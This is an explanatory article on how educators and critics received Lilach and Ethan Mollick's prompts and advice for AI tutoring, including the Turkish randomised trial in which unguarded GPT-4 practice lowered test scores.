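# Reception and criticism of Lilach and Ethan Mollick's approach to AI in education

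## What the Mollicks advise and how their tutor prompt works

Lilach Mollick and Ethan Mollick, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, write advice for teachers on using large language models. These are AI systems, such as GPT-4, that are trained on text and write replies to users. The Mollicks urge teachers to try these systems now and experiment to find out what helps their own students. They also publish free prompts, written instructions that a teacher or student pastes into a chatbot such as ChatGPT to make it act as a tutor, coach or role-play partner. Many educators have welcomed the advice and prompts as practical. Critics say the evidence does not yet justify the enthusiasm, and a trial in Turkish schools, in which practice with plain GPT-4 harmed students' learning, has intensified the dispute.

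Ethan Mollick is an associate professor who studies innovation and entrepreneurship, and the faculty director of Wharton's Generative AI Labs. Lilach Mollick co-founded the lab and is a senior research fellow there, according to its *About Us* page. She works on teaching strategies that use AI, and has helped build educational games and tools for classrooms. He has the wider audience, through the newsletter One Useful Thing and the book *Co-Intelligence*. Their classroom advice comes mostly from four papers they wrote together between December 2022 and April 2024.

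### From the AI's mistakes to the teacher's desk

The earliest paper, *New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots* (Mollick and Mollick, 2022), appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when much of the discussion in education was about cheating. It proposed three assignments that use the chatbot's unreliability. In one, students ask ChatGPT to illustrate the Abilene paradox, in which a group settles on a course that most of its members privately oppose. In the paper's sample output, ChatGPT defined the paradox correctly but told a story that did not fit the definition, about aliens who argue openly over where to land on Earth and never decide. The student has to work out why the story does not fit. In another assignment, the student plays teacher and coaches the chatbot through successive drafts of an essay. In the third, ChatGPT lists the steps of a process, such as earning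 a doctorate, and the student must add a step, remove one and explain what the chatbot missed.

That last exercise addresses the illusion of explanatory depth, people's habit of overrating how well they could explain something. Ethan Mollick uses a related term, illusory knowledge, for students' belief that they have learned when AI help has undermined their learning. The Mollicks say outright that all three assignments assume a student who already knows something about the topic. The assignments will probably stop working as models improve, since they need a model whose mistakes a student can catch. The Mollicks called the work a "limited first step".

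*Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms* (Mollick and Mollick, March 2023) has the teacher use the AI instead. It covers five techniques that research on learning supports but that overworked teachers struggle to fit in: giving many varied examples, explaining an idea in several ways, setting frequent low-stakes quizzes, asking students what confused them, and spacing out practice by returning to a topic after a week and again after a month. Each technique comes with a prompt. With the quiz prompt, a teacher tells the chatbot what to test and for whom, and gets back multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers and an explained answer key. The teacher is supposed to check everything before a student sees it, because the model can "hallucinate", or make up facts that sound right. Washington and Lee University's *5 Text Prompts for ChatGPT that Professors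 Need to Try!* (2023) called the paper a "FANTASTIC resource".

That paper gives good evidence for the techniques. Psychologists had shown well before ChatGPT that students remember more when they have to retrieve what they learned. But nobody could have known in March 2023, when GPT-4 was days old, whether quizzes and examples it drafted would teach as well as those a good teacher writes. The later papers also combine proven methods with an unproven way of delivering them. Ethan Mollick's answer was that "we have to experiment", as he told fellow instructors in his own summary, *Using AI to make teaching easier & more impactful*, on One Useful Thing. He also reminded worried instructors that, despite decades of hype, innovations from video-cassette classes to online courses had not replaced teaching.

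### Seven roles for a chatbot

Until then, the Mollicks had avoided the obvious use of letting students learn directly from the chatbot. In *Assigning AI*, a June 2023 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick cited concerns about the ethics of how companies train the models, the models' biases, and above all their tendency to make things up. He changed his mind partly because the approach showed promise and partly because students were already using chatbots this way. The post announced a paper, also called *Assigning AI*, which has become the best known of the four, with nearly 59,000 downloads listed on SSRN, a repository for research papers.

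*Assigning AI* (Mollick and Mollick, 2023) describes seven roles that a teacher can assign to a model, each with a benefit and a risk.

| Role | What the model does | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Gives feedback on a student's work | Frequent feedback improves results, even if the student ignores some of it | The student accepts faulty feedback without examining it |
| Tutor | Teaches a topic directly | Personal instruction is very effective | Patchy knowledge and a serious danger of invented facts |
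| Coach | Prompts students to reflect on their own thinking | Reflection and self-regulation improve results | A tone that does not suit the student; bad advice |
| Teammate | Offers a team other viewpoints | Teams work better together | Errors, and "personality" clashes with the team |
| Student | Plays a pupil whom the human student teaches | Teaching others is a powerful way to learn | Errors and arguing derail the exercise |
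| Simulator | Sets up a role-play for practice | Practice helps students apply knowledge in new situations | A scenario with the wrong degree of realism |
| Tool | Carries out tasks | Students get more done in the same time | Students hand over the thinking as well as the work |

The Mollicks rated the risk of invented facts highest when the AI acts as a tutor and lowest when it plays the student, since finding its errors is then the exercise. The risk is also lower for a coach, because a coach mostly asks questions. In one coaching prompt, students imagine that their team project has already failed and write down every reason they can think of.

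Mollick and Mollick treat AI as a tool differently from the other roles. They call it "in many ways the most exciting use of AI", but the June 2023 version of the paper has one paragraph on it, with no prompt, no instructions for students and no discussion of how to limit the risk. A student who simply opens a chatbot and types in a homework question is also using it as a tool. This is unguarded access, meaning use of a general chatbot with no instructions that protect learning. A tutor with guardrails has design choices, in its prompt or software, that stop it from doing the student's work. The Turkish trial compared unguarded access through GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chatbot without safeguards, with a guarded tutor called GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

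### The tutor prompt, step by step

The Mollicks' own guardrails are in their tutor prompt, a set of written instructions that make a chatbot question and guide a student instead of giving answers. The 2023 version is about 300 words of plain English. They based it on research into human tutoring, which suggests that students gain most when they have to produce explanations and answers themselves, and less when they listen to a clear explanation.

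A session starts with the chatbot introducing itself as an upbeat, encouraging AI tutor. It then puts three questions to the student, one at a time, waiting for a reply to each:

1. What would you like to learn about?
2. Are you a high school student, a college student or a professional?
3. What do you already know about the topic?

The model may start teaching only after this, using explanations, examples and analogies fitted to the student's level and prior knowledge. The key instruction from here on is not to give immediate answers or solutions. Instead, the model must ask leading questions and have the student explain their thinking. If the student struggles or answers wrongly, it can restate the goal, give a hint or ask them to do part of the task. It praises the student for improving. It should try to end its messages with a question so that the student has to keep producing ideas.

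Once the student seems to understand the concept well enough for their level, the AI tutor asks them to explain it in their own words or give examples. If they can, the tutor ends the conversation and offers further help.

*Instructors as Innovators* (Mollick and Mollick, 2024) includes a longer, stricter version of the prompt. The 2023 version ruled out "immediate" answers, and the 2024 version adds that the model must not give the answer when the student asks for it. The model must also keep to the learning goal and never ask whether the student understands, because a beginner may not know. Instead, the student has to show understanding by restating the idea, connecting an example to it or applying it to a new problem. The same prompt appears first on a Wharton web page, Mollick and Mollick's *Prompt: Student Exercises*, followed by older versions tuned to different models.

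They needed those versions because a model may not follow the prompt. Mollick and Mollick reported in 2023 that even GPT-4 sometimes failed to ask one question at a time or left out the analogy. Of the five chatbots in their compatibility chart, only ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing in its "creative" mode could run the tutor prompt. The other three were ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. By 2024 the stronger Claude and Gemini models could run it, but they tended to let the student lead and to ask "Do you follow?" even when the prompt included a warning that students may be unable to judge. Mollick and Mollick suggested adding a blunter rule, partly in capitals.

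The prompt's design has two limits, whichever model runs it. It governs only the conversation where it is pasted, so a student who wants the answer can open another window and ask there. The model also decides when the student has understood, and no outside test checks that decision.

### One homework question, two ways

The following example is illustrative. It is not a transcript, and real chatbots vary from one attempt to the next.

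Suppose a student has to work out the original price of a jacket that costs $80 after a 20 per cent discount. If the student types the question into a default chatbot, it will most likely give a full solution. The sale price is 80 per cent of the original, so the chatbot divides 80 by 0.8 and answers $100, probably with the steps set out. The student copies this down and has finished the homework correctly in half a minute.

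Under the tutor prompt, the same student first has to say that the topic is percentages, that they are in high school, and that they know how to take a percentage off a price. The chatbot gives a short explanation with a different example, then asks how the student would start on the jacket. The student adds 20 per cent to $80 and gets $96. The chatbot suggests checking this answer by taking 20 per cent off $96, rather than correcting it. That gives $76.80, which is too low, so the student knows something is wrong. As a hint, the chatbot asks which price the shop took the 20 per cent from. The student sees that $80 must be 80 per cent of the old price, does the division and gets $100. The chatbot then asks why adding 20 per cent back didn't work. Under the 2024 version, it might also set a new problem, such as a town that grew by 25 per cent to 500 people, to see whether the student can work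 out that it started with 400.

Both students hand in the same answer. The tutored student has done the division, made the standard mistake and learned why it is a mistake, which has taken perhaps ten minutes. With a deadline in the morning, plenty of students would rather get the answer in half a minute, and nothing in the prompt would change that preference.

### What the authors warned of in 2023

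The Mollicks warned about invented facts, biases that the models may pick up in training, and risks to the privacy of whatever students type in. They wrote their guidelines to keep students from growing complacent about the AI's output. They also warned of "a substantial risk that students will use AI as a crutch, undermining learning", and described the seven uses as in their infancy and "largely untested". They wrote all of this in June 2023, before the trials that critics now cite.

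The Mollicks gave students duties along with the prompts. Students are responsible for their own work, and they are expected to check facts against trusted sources, avoid sharing personal information, and take charge if the chatbot gets stuck in a loop. Afterwards they hand in the whole conversation with a paragraph on what they learned and whether the information was accurate.

The Mollicks advise teachers to try the tutor several times on the exact topic they plan to teach, and to try to break it by demanding the answer and by making the mistakes their students usually make. If it keeps inventing things, they say, teachers may want to drop it for that topic. They also advise teachers to demonstrate the prompt in class, discuss its limits, attend to local privacy law and let students opt out.

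These safeguards protect fairly well against invented facts, provided that the teacher does the testing. Checking by students is less reliable, because people go to a tutor for subjects they don't know, and Mollick and Mollick conceded in 2024 that such students may be unable to spot an error or may lack the confidence to question it. The safeguards offer less protection against students using AI as a crutch. A submitted transcript lets a teacher see who did the thinking in that conversation, but a teacher with 120 students will not read many transcripts closely.

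The tone also differed between publications. In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick's answer on universal AI tutors was "probably not yet", because the models forgot things, could not connect topics and were far less perceptive than a person. He also called AI's promise for learners "undeniable" in that post, and Wharton's *Research and Tools on AI and Education* page uses that passage to present the paper. A teacher who reads only the summary sees the promise and a general mention of "dangers", but not the words "largely untested", which are in the paper.

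### Teachers as builders

By April 2024 the Mollicks had shifted the work, and much of the responsibility, to instructors. *Instructors as Innovators* argues that anyone who can break a task into steps and judge how a student is doing already has the skills to write a good prompt, so teachers need not wait for a company to sell them a product. The Mollicks had been building educational simulations for over a decade and knew how much they cost; now a teacher could make a rough one from a page of text. Their sample exercises include a negotiation with a character played by the AI, a session in which the student helps Hamlet set goals, and a story about groupthink for the student to analyze.

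The Mollicks supplied "blueprints", prompts that have a chatbot write other prompts, for teachers without time to write their own. With the tutor blueprint, the chatbot asks the teacher about a topic, its key elements and the points where learners usually get stuck. The chatbot then writes a tutor prompt that includes those details. This fixes a weakness of the general tutor prompt, which contains nothing about any particular subject or its common misconceptions.

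As their proposals became more ambitious, the Mollicks added more cautions. "Generative AI models are not built to teach," they wrote, and students who let AI do the work for them might suffer "learning loss". They advised teachers to assign only tutors that they have tested themselves, and provided a table of nine checks, including whether the prompt works repeatedly, whether it holds up when a student argues or demands the answer, and whether it suits both strong and struggling students. The lab's current *Prompt Library* repeats much of this advice. It carries the notice "Use prompts at your own risk, outputs may not be correct," and allows anyone to reuse and adapt the prompts, even commercially, if they credit the Mollicks.

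A teacher who runs all nine checks will know whether a prompt works as intended, but can hardly tell from a single class whether students learn from it. Mollick and Mollick accepted this. They cited a couple of early studies as signs of promise for AI tutors, called their own exercises "a starting point" and a "preliminary proof-of-concept", and asked researchers to run experiments that would isolate the effect of particular uses of AI.

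The standard experiment of that kind is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people or classes to conditions by chance so that they can attribute differences in outcome to the conditions. Some classes might practise with a tutor prompt, others with a plain chatbot and others with the textbook alone. Afterwards everyone sits an unassisted test, meaning one taken without AI, because a score earned with a chatbot reflects the chatbot's abilities as well as the student's. To compare results across studies that use different tests, researchers often express them in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. If an exam's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points.

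## How educators have received the advice

University teaching centres, which help academics design courses, took up the Mollicks' material early, mainly because staff could use it the same day. The University of Virginia's centre lists Mollick and Mollick's *Assigning AI* with a recommendation signed "Jess", who thought the sample prompts and output "bring the ideas to life" and would work across subjects. The centre also prints the abstract, which mentions the risks of error, bias and complacency. In *The Coming Homework Apocalypse*, Colorado State University recommended a post by Ethan Mollick with almost the same title, praising his "succinct and clear-eyed" account of which common assignments chatbots would disrupt and what teachers could do about it. In the more hopeful options, teachers build some use of AI into an assignment and hold students accountable for the accuracy of their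 work.

Washington and Lee University shortened the material the most. Its page linked to Ethan Mollick's summary for professors with no time to read the March 2023 paper, and printed five prompts to copy for those with no time to read the summary. The page leaves out the paper's instruction to check what the chatbot produces before students see it. It also labels four of the five prompts as Ethan Mollick's, although he wrote the paper with Lilach Mollick. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *AI Prompt Library* presents the whole prompt collection as his.

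Universities have also shared the Mollicks' five-part video course. The University of Nicosia's *Practical AI for Instructors and Students by Wharton School* (2023) embeds all five videos, and the State University of New York lists the course as *Wharton Interactive Crash Course*. Jeremy Singer of the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, introduced a podcast, *AI Scholar Ethan Mollick on the Future of Learning with Jeremy Singer*, by calling Ethan Mollick "one of the clearest voices" on AI and learning. These recommendations are good evidence that busy teachers could pick up the material and use it, but they provide no evidence about its effect on students' learning.

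### Reviews of *Co-Intelligence*

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024) brought the advice to a much larger audience. Two chapters cover education, and four rules sum up the approach: try AI on every task; stay "the human in the loop" by checking what the AI produces; treat the AI as a person and give it a particular character; and expect every later model to be better than the current one.

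Teachers liked the restraint of the education chapters of Mollick's book. Sarah Cooper, a history teacher and associate head of a Californian school, wrote in *What to Expect from AI in Class and Beyond* that she was "newly optimistic" and relieved that Mollick does not want every student to become an expert prompt writer. *Book review* (2025), on an economics teacher's blog called Sex, Drugs and Economics, described the book as "essential reading", largely because Mollick argues that students still have to learn facts in order to judge an AI's answers. Eden Armstrong of the Baltic Defence College, which trains military officers, places herself mostly among the sceptics. Yet in *Book Review* (2025) she found the education chapter "particularly compelling" because Mollick treats AI as exposing long-standing weaknesses in assignments and exams.

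Readers who already followed AI got less out of *Co-Intelligence*. Christopher Eaton, who teaches academic writing at the University of Toronto Mississauga, wrote in *Review of Co-intelligence* (2024) that he would put a "start here" banner on the book for colleagues new to AI, but he thought it did not advance the discussion. By 2025, some readers also found it dated. Ethan Mollick partly agreed in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (2026), writing that the book described "a world of chatbots and earlier AI models".

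Several academic reviewers complained that Mollick names ethical problems and then moves on. Charlie Lim (2024), in *Book Review. Mollick, Ethan (2024). Co-intelligence*, wanted a deeper treatment of the ethics and risks. Sakar and Nayak (2026), in *Co-Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Human Work and Learning*, admired the book's balance but found little sustained analysis of data ownership, corporate power or the economics of AI in the global south. Michael Ridley, a retired university librarian, asked in *Ethan Mollick. Co-Intelligence* (2024) who "we" are in Mollick's assurance that "we are going to decide" what AI does. Armstrong argues that constant experimentation puts the burden of adjustment on individuals and organisations, when developers and regulators should carry it.

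Armstrong acknowledges that a popular book can't cover everything. But her point is especially relevant in schools, where the individuals concerned are teachers. Those who use the Mollicks' free prompts also take on the testing, privacy checks and supervision.

Critics who name anyone mostly name Ethan Mollick alone, partly because he wrote *Co-Intelligence* by himself and partly because he has the larger audience. Leonard Waks, an emeritus professor of education, does cite the joint paper *Instructors as Innovators* in his *Review of Co-Intelligence* (2025). On the whole, though, critics have argued less about the Mollicks' joint prompts, the easiest part of their work to test, than about what Ethan Mollick has written about AI.

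### Promise and evidence

Eaton's main disappointment was the shortage of data. He had hoped that someone with Mollick's platform would bring more of it to a field full of conjecture. He found some useful case studies and a refined version of the newsletter, but thought the book in places "borders on being a puff piece for AI". Ridley also found the research support light and detected some "technology cheerleading". He cited Mollick's statement that nobody had ever built a generally applicable technology that boosts our intelligence, which overlooks the alphabet.

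Wharton Interactive's publicity for *Teaching with AI* introduced AI, and GPT-4 in particular, as a tool that can "potentially act as the ultimate educational technology". The page also repeats Ethan Mollick's sentence about AI's "undeniable" promise for students "of all ability levels". If that sentence describes only promise and not results, it has almost no content, because no number of failed trials could disprove it. A busy head teacher would take it to mean that AI will help weak and strong students alike, which nobody had shown by June 2023. Wharton Generative AI Labs now uses more careful language. Its home page describes Primer, a system teachers use to build simulations, as a "proof of concept" and a "research prototype".

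The book's weakest evidence is the "two sigma" result, named after the symbol for a standard deviation. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor outscored students in ordinary classes by two standard deviations. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 30 points, enough to lift an average student above about 98 per cent of the comparison group. Because a tutor for every child would cost too much, Bloom challenged researchers to find an equally effective way to teach groups. An AI tutor looks like a way round the problem, and Mollick presents it as one.

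In *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel (2024) objects that Bloom's students received more than tutoring and that nobody has replicated the result. In *A Lesson For AI Tutors*, the newsletter Mathchops adds that Bloom took his data from two graduate students' work, and quotes von Hippel on a 2020 review of 96 tutoring studies, none of which found a two-sigma effect.

Mollick did qualify the claim, adding in brackets that "not all studies of tutoring have found as large an impact", in a passage of the book that Tom Johnson (2025) quotes in *Book review of "Co-Intelligence"*. "Not all" leads a reader to expect that a good many did. The caveat had little effect on his reviewers. Lim wrote that AI could achieve the improvement Bloom envisioned. Johnson, a technical writer with children at school, quoted the caveat, added "whatever that means" after "two standard deviations", and asked why schools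 were rejecting nearly free tutors for every student.

The case for tutoring does not depend on Bloom's figure. Education Next, the magazine that published von Hippel's article, followed it with *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. But the book can no longer rely on Bloom's figure for the size of the gain, and there was never much reason to assume that a chatbot would match a human tutor. The AI-tutoring trial that Mollick cited in May 2026 found a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, or a little over 2 points on the same exam. That gain is worthwhile, but it is less than a tenth of the two standard deviations Bloom reported.

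Ethan Mollick also relies on what he sees and hears as a teacher. In a 2024 joint interview, Sarlin and Kornell's *AI Hype and Reality in Education with Ethan and Lilach Mollick*, he said that his students' thinking and project ideas had improved more than he expected, and that he hadn't met many teachers who had experimented with AI and found it useless. He gave no weight to students liking AI, which he said "is never an indicator of anything".

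In *Beyond Co-Intelligence* (2024), Rob Nelson, an academic technology director at Mollick's own university, questions how representative the testimony from teachers is. He draws on Laurence Holt's "5 percent problem". Holt found that much of the research promoting personalised learning software counts only the students who used the product as recommended, about one in twenty. Nelson suspects that the positive reports about chatbots come from a similarly small group of enthusiastic teachers and writers. His figure for teachers is a guess, but his worry is sound, because teachers who tried a chatbot and lost interest do not give talks about it, and a professor famous for AI is unlikely to meet them.

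### Writing

John Warner, a columnist and long-time writing teacher, reads Ethan Mollick closely but disagrees with him on the issue Warner cares about most. In *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing* (2026), a post in his newsletter The Biblioracle, Warner calls Mollick "one of my most important guides to AI" and "the AI-whisperer for the consultant class".

Warner sees writing as communication between one unique intelligence and another, so he thinks someone who gets a first draft or a set of ideas from a chatbot is no longer writing. He saw the problem long before ChatGPT, in students whom schools had drilled in the five-paragraph essay. They turned in what he calls "writing-related simulations", padded with thesaurus words because long words sounded smart. He also cites a *New York Times* article by Rebecca Winthrop on two studies in which students who wrote with AI explored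 a narrower range of ideas. He considers it "a rather dubious proposition" to ask beginners to work out how to write alongside AI.

Warner was responding to *Choosing to Stay Human*, a post on One Useful Thing in which Mollick had conceded a good deal. Mollick complains there of AI-written posts that are "meaning-shaped attention vampires", tiring to decode and ultimately empty. He says his own style came from good teachers, rewrites and mean online comments, and that he would have lost something important to his career and happiness if a chatbot had let him skip all that. He cites the Turkish trial as a case of AI bypassing the effort that learning needs. But he still has AI check everything he writes and play the part of different readers. He thinks it can be a fantastic tool for good writers and can help people who struggle to get their ideas across. He condemns using it by default. Warner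 objects even to the simulated readers, arguing that picturing an audience is a skill that writers stop practising when they hand it to a chatbot.

Eaton had raised the same concern two years earlier, about how Mollick used AI in writing *Co-Intelligence*. When Mollick was stuck on a passage, he had an AI write ten sample paragraphs. He used none of them, but seeing them helped him find a structure. Eaton could imagine his own students improving their work that way. He also pointed out that Mollick was stuck because he did not yet know how to express the thought, so the AI may have shaped the thought as well as the paragraph. Eaton feared that this kind of help could hinder a student's long-term growth as a writer.

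Armstrong had not meant to use AI for her review, but the book's opening pages persuaded her to experiment. She asked ChatGPT to reorganise her draft and to point out repetition without changing it. ChatGPT also reworded sentences and altered some content, which she noticed only after five or six rounds. She blamed her own loose prompts and poor checking, restored what she could, and reported that she no longer felt like the sole author. Although she was wary of AI, she had not been looking for changes she hadn't asked for, and students are no more likely to look for them.

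On beginners, Mollick's own argument supports Warner. Mollick defends AI most warmly when good writers use it, and he became a good writer through slow practice. But Warner goes beyond his evidence when he calls AI "all downside" in writing. The studies he mentions concern writing that students produced with AI, so they offer little evidence about students who write a draft alone and then ask AI for criticism, as in the Mollicks' mentor exercise. In a comment on Warner's post, a high school English teacher of 20 years made the best case for the other side. The teacher wrote that schools had kept social media out of the classroom and so lost the chance to teach students how to resist it, but that if AI is in the classroom, a teacher can at least show students its limits.

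Cooper had asked of the book at what age students should write an essay entirely by themselves, and when they may start getting feedback from AI. She guessed that Mollick would allow it at every level, and wanted guidelines for "what comes when". He still gives none in his 2026 post, where he admits that for any specific task we mostly don't know yet what is important to keep.

### Treating AI like a person

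Nelson objects to the third rule in *Co-Intelligence*. He argues that when people treat a language model's output as the product of a mind, they misunderstand how the model works and overlook what it might be good for. In his view, calling the model a teaching assistant, when it is a teaching machine, makes its failings as educational technology harder to see. Ridley thought the other three rules were wise but said that this one "misses the mark in a very serious way", because machines do not deserve even a metaphorical comparison with people.

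The objection applies to *Assigning AI* as well as the book, since most of the roles the paper gives AI are human ones, such as mentor, coach and teammate. Nelson doubts that students will engage with AI in these roles. He finds it hard enough to review a paper with a student in person, and asks why students who skip office hours would make the effort with a chatbot. He sees more potential in having groups of students work on a model together and explore its limits.

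Mollick answered this kind of criticism before the book came out, in *On the necessity of a sin*, on One Useful Thing (March 2024). He accepts that treating AI as a person carries risks: people may believe that the machine shares their feelings, tell a company their secrets, or forget who controls the system. He says he is speaking metaphorically when he writes that an AI "thinks". He defends the habit on practical grounds, arguing that language models are unlike ordinary software because the same input can produce different output, and that their typical faults, such as invented facts and false confidence, look more human than mechanical. Two of the best basic prompting techniques, telling the model who it is and giving it clear steps, resemble managing a person. Mollick also suggests that an obviously fake personality, such as a stressed-out intern called Sydney, could make people safer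 because they wouldn't trust it completely.

This advice works for someone writing a prompt, who knows that the person is a fiction and can use it as a technique. Nelson's worry applies better to the student, who meets only an upbeat, encouraging tutor and never sees the instructions behind it. The distinction is also easy to miss. Lim, summarising the book for other teachers, reported that the third rule advises treating AI as a tool "rather than a human-like entity", which is closer to Nelson's view than to Mollick's.

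### Whether teachers have a choice

Nelson calls the argument that teachers must build AI into their courses "Eat your AI vegetables, or else!" Its proponents tell students that the classmate who learned AI will get the job, and tell teachers that they must learn AI or be replaced by it. Nelson aims his criticism more at the conventional wisdom and the book *Teaching with AI* by José Antonio Bowen and C. Edward Watson than at Mollick. He had himself told teachers to experiment, but he doubts that anyone can confidently forecast AI's effects on education, and thinks that skills that look important with today's models may lose their value.

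Nelson refers readers to Dan Meyer, who writes about mathematics teaching, and Marc Watkins for the broader sceptical case. In his summary, chatbots are "not that good at helping most students learn", although students who already want to teach themselves may benefit. This criticism applies to chatbots in general, whoever writes the prompts.

Armstrong objects for different reasons. She dislikes the suggestion that sceptics mainly fear for their jobs, and she thinks trial and error is a poor fit for officers who will act on what they learned. She concedes that mistakes in an ordinary classroom rarely end in disaster. They can still do harm, though, such as when students lose a term of algebra.

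Ethan Mollick expresses few such doubts in his public statements about the future. In Kigotho (2024), *Wharton's Ethan Mollick*, he said there is "no doubt" that education will adapt to AI in ways that improve learning. In the joint interview, he called the debate over hype a straw man, because students and teachers were already using AI in large numbers and nobody serious in his field was claiming that it would fix everything or replace teachers. Wide use shows that people find a tool convenient, but it is weak evidence of learning, since students will always use the quickest way to finish homework. A page that calls AI potentially "the ultimate educational technology" also comes fairly close to the claim that he said nobody serious was making, that AI would fix everything.

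He has never said, however, that AI belongs in every lesson. In the same interview he defended handwritten exams and said that teachers get to decide where to draw the line, but that "just saying no" is also a bad answer. By May 2026 he worried that companies and employers were setting habits that would be hard to reverse. He thought that limits built into AI systems might help, but that better tools could solve only part of the problem and that commercial pressure mostly worked against them. He wrote that much would depend on people's own choices.

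Lilach Mollick was more guarded in the interview about what the models could do. She said that without a good prompt they play a tutor only on "a very superficial level", and that they may invent facts and give explanations that ignore what the student already knows. A prompt can bring them closer to a good teacher but can't make them as good as one. Yet when Kornell asked whether institutions might sensibly wait for better technology, she was as firm as her co-author: "I don't think that anyone should wait." She said AI comes with no instruction manual, so experts in each field have to spend hours finding out where it fails, then publish what did and didn't work. The lab had done this for a simulator in which students practise pitching to investors, releasing its prompts and an account of what the AI did well and what the developers had to add.

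Trying out a chatbot is a sound way to learn what the model can do, but it cannot show whether a class has learned more. A teacher who gives the chatbot to every student has no similar class for comparison.

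## The Turkish trial of GPT-4 with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomised trial they ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. The three lead researchers, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Alp Sungu, work at the University of Pennsylvania, as the Mollicks do, and they thank Lilach Mollick for her feedback. They posted the paper in July 2024 and published it in PNAS a year later as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), with the same headline results.

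About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered roughly 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already seen and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems. Finally, they put away their books and laptops and took an unassisted test. Each test question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

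Only the practice period differed between the three conditions. Control classes used their notes and textbooks. Students in the other classes could use those too, and each also had a laptop running either GPT Base or GPT Tutor. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the conditions as far as the timetable and the 52 available laptops allowed. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school selects those students. Independent graders marked the work, and both the practice and the test counted towards students' grades.

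### Scores with the AI and without it

Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. On the unassisted test, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, and the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower.

| Condition | Practice score out of 100 | Unassisted test score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
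| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The score for each AI group is the control group's average plus the researchers' estimate of that chatbot's effect. The estimates adjust for students' earlier grades and other factors.

The percentages look dramatic partly because the problems were hard and the control group scored low. The loss with GPT Base was 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A simpler, preregistered comparison that does not adjust for earlier grades gives a loss of 3.5 marks, and other analyses give losses of up to 6.9. The loss is statistically significant in every analysis.

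GPT Tutor's estimated effect on the test was a loss of 0.4 marks, with a margin of error of about 2.5 marks either way. It could have slightly helped or harmed learning, but a large effect is unlikely. Both chatbots also narrowed the spread of scores during practice, mainly by raising weaker students' scores, but the spread was no narrower on the test. This gives some reason to doubt that AI will help students of all ability levels.

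### Why practice scores rose while learning fell

Students learn from a practice problem by working it out. If a chatbot gives them the answer, they can skip that work, so a class can score higher on practice problems and learn less. These students also had a good reason to ask for answers, since their practice marks counted.

Most students with GPT Base seem to have used it to get answers. Bastani and colleagues classified each student's first message about each problem. In the first session, 38 per cent of these only repeated the question, 29 per cent asked for the answer and 8 per cent asked for help. By the fourth session, requests for the answer had risen to 36 per cent. Sungu told Tech & Learning that students may use AI "as an answer machine".

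By the fourth session, students with GPT Tutor most often opened with an attempt at the answer, such as "is f(0) = 6". They sent more messages per problem than students with GPT Base and spent about two minutes longer with the chatbot than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes. But their practice scores also overstate what they had learned, because GPT Tutor told them whether an answer was right and they could keep trying until one was.

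GPT Base was a poor source to copy from. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 per cent of its replies and made arithmetic errors in 8 per cent.

Another possible explanation for the harm is that students learned wrong methods from those errors. If so, they should have done especially badly on test questions that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this where GPT Base had used a wrong method, and only a weak sign where it had made an arithmetic slip. Both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that students were copying, since students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic slips. The estimates imply that about two thirds of the loss would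 have remained on problems that GPT Base always got right, but they are too imprecise to rule out no loss on those problems. A more accurate chatbot would therefore probably have reduced the harm without removing it.

### What GPT Tutor contained

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and looked the same to students, who could not see the prompts. In the GPT Base prompt, the researchers gave GPT-4 the current problem and told it to tutor the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer therefore usually got it, and the instruction to tutor was not enough to protect learning.

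The GPT Tutor prompt had much stricter rules. GPT-4 had to ask for the student's work so far and could not help until the student had shown it. It then had to give as little information as possible, adding more only if the student was still stuck. A hint could include the next step, but never the full solution. The model had to keep to the problem and ignore attempts to override these rules. If a student produced a correct answer without guidance, the model had to ask for an explanation.

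Teachers at the school wrote the rest of the prompt for each practice problem, including one or more correct solutions and a list of common mistakes with ways to respond to them. In one eleventh-grade problem, students must find the equation of the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Its prompt contains the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. If a student has not started, GPT-4 should ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student says the slope is 2 because they read off the number in front of x, GPT-4 should warn them that the equation is not yet in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3.

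A student who pastes the Mollicks' general tutor prompt into a chatbot gets similar rules but none of this material.

| Feature | GPT Base | GPT Tutor | The Mollicks' general tutor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against giving the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the problem | Yes | Yes | Only if the student types it in |
| Correct solution | No | Yes | No |
| Common mistakes, with responses | No | Yes | No |
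| A new problem to test understanding | No | No | Yes, as one option |
| Other websites within reach | No | No | Usually |

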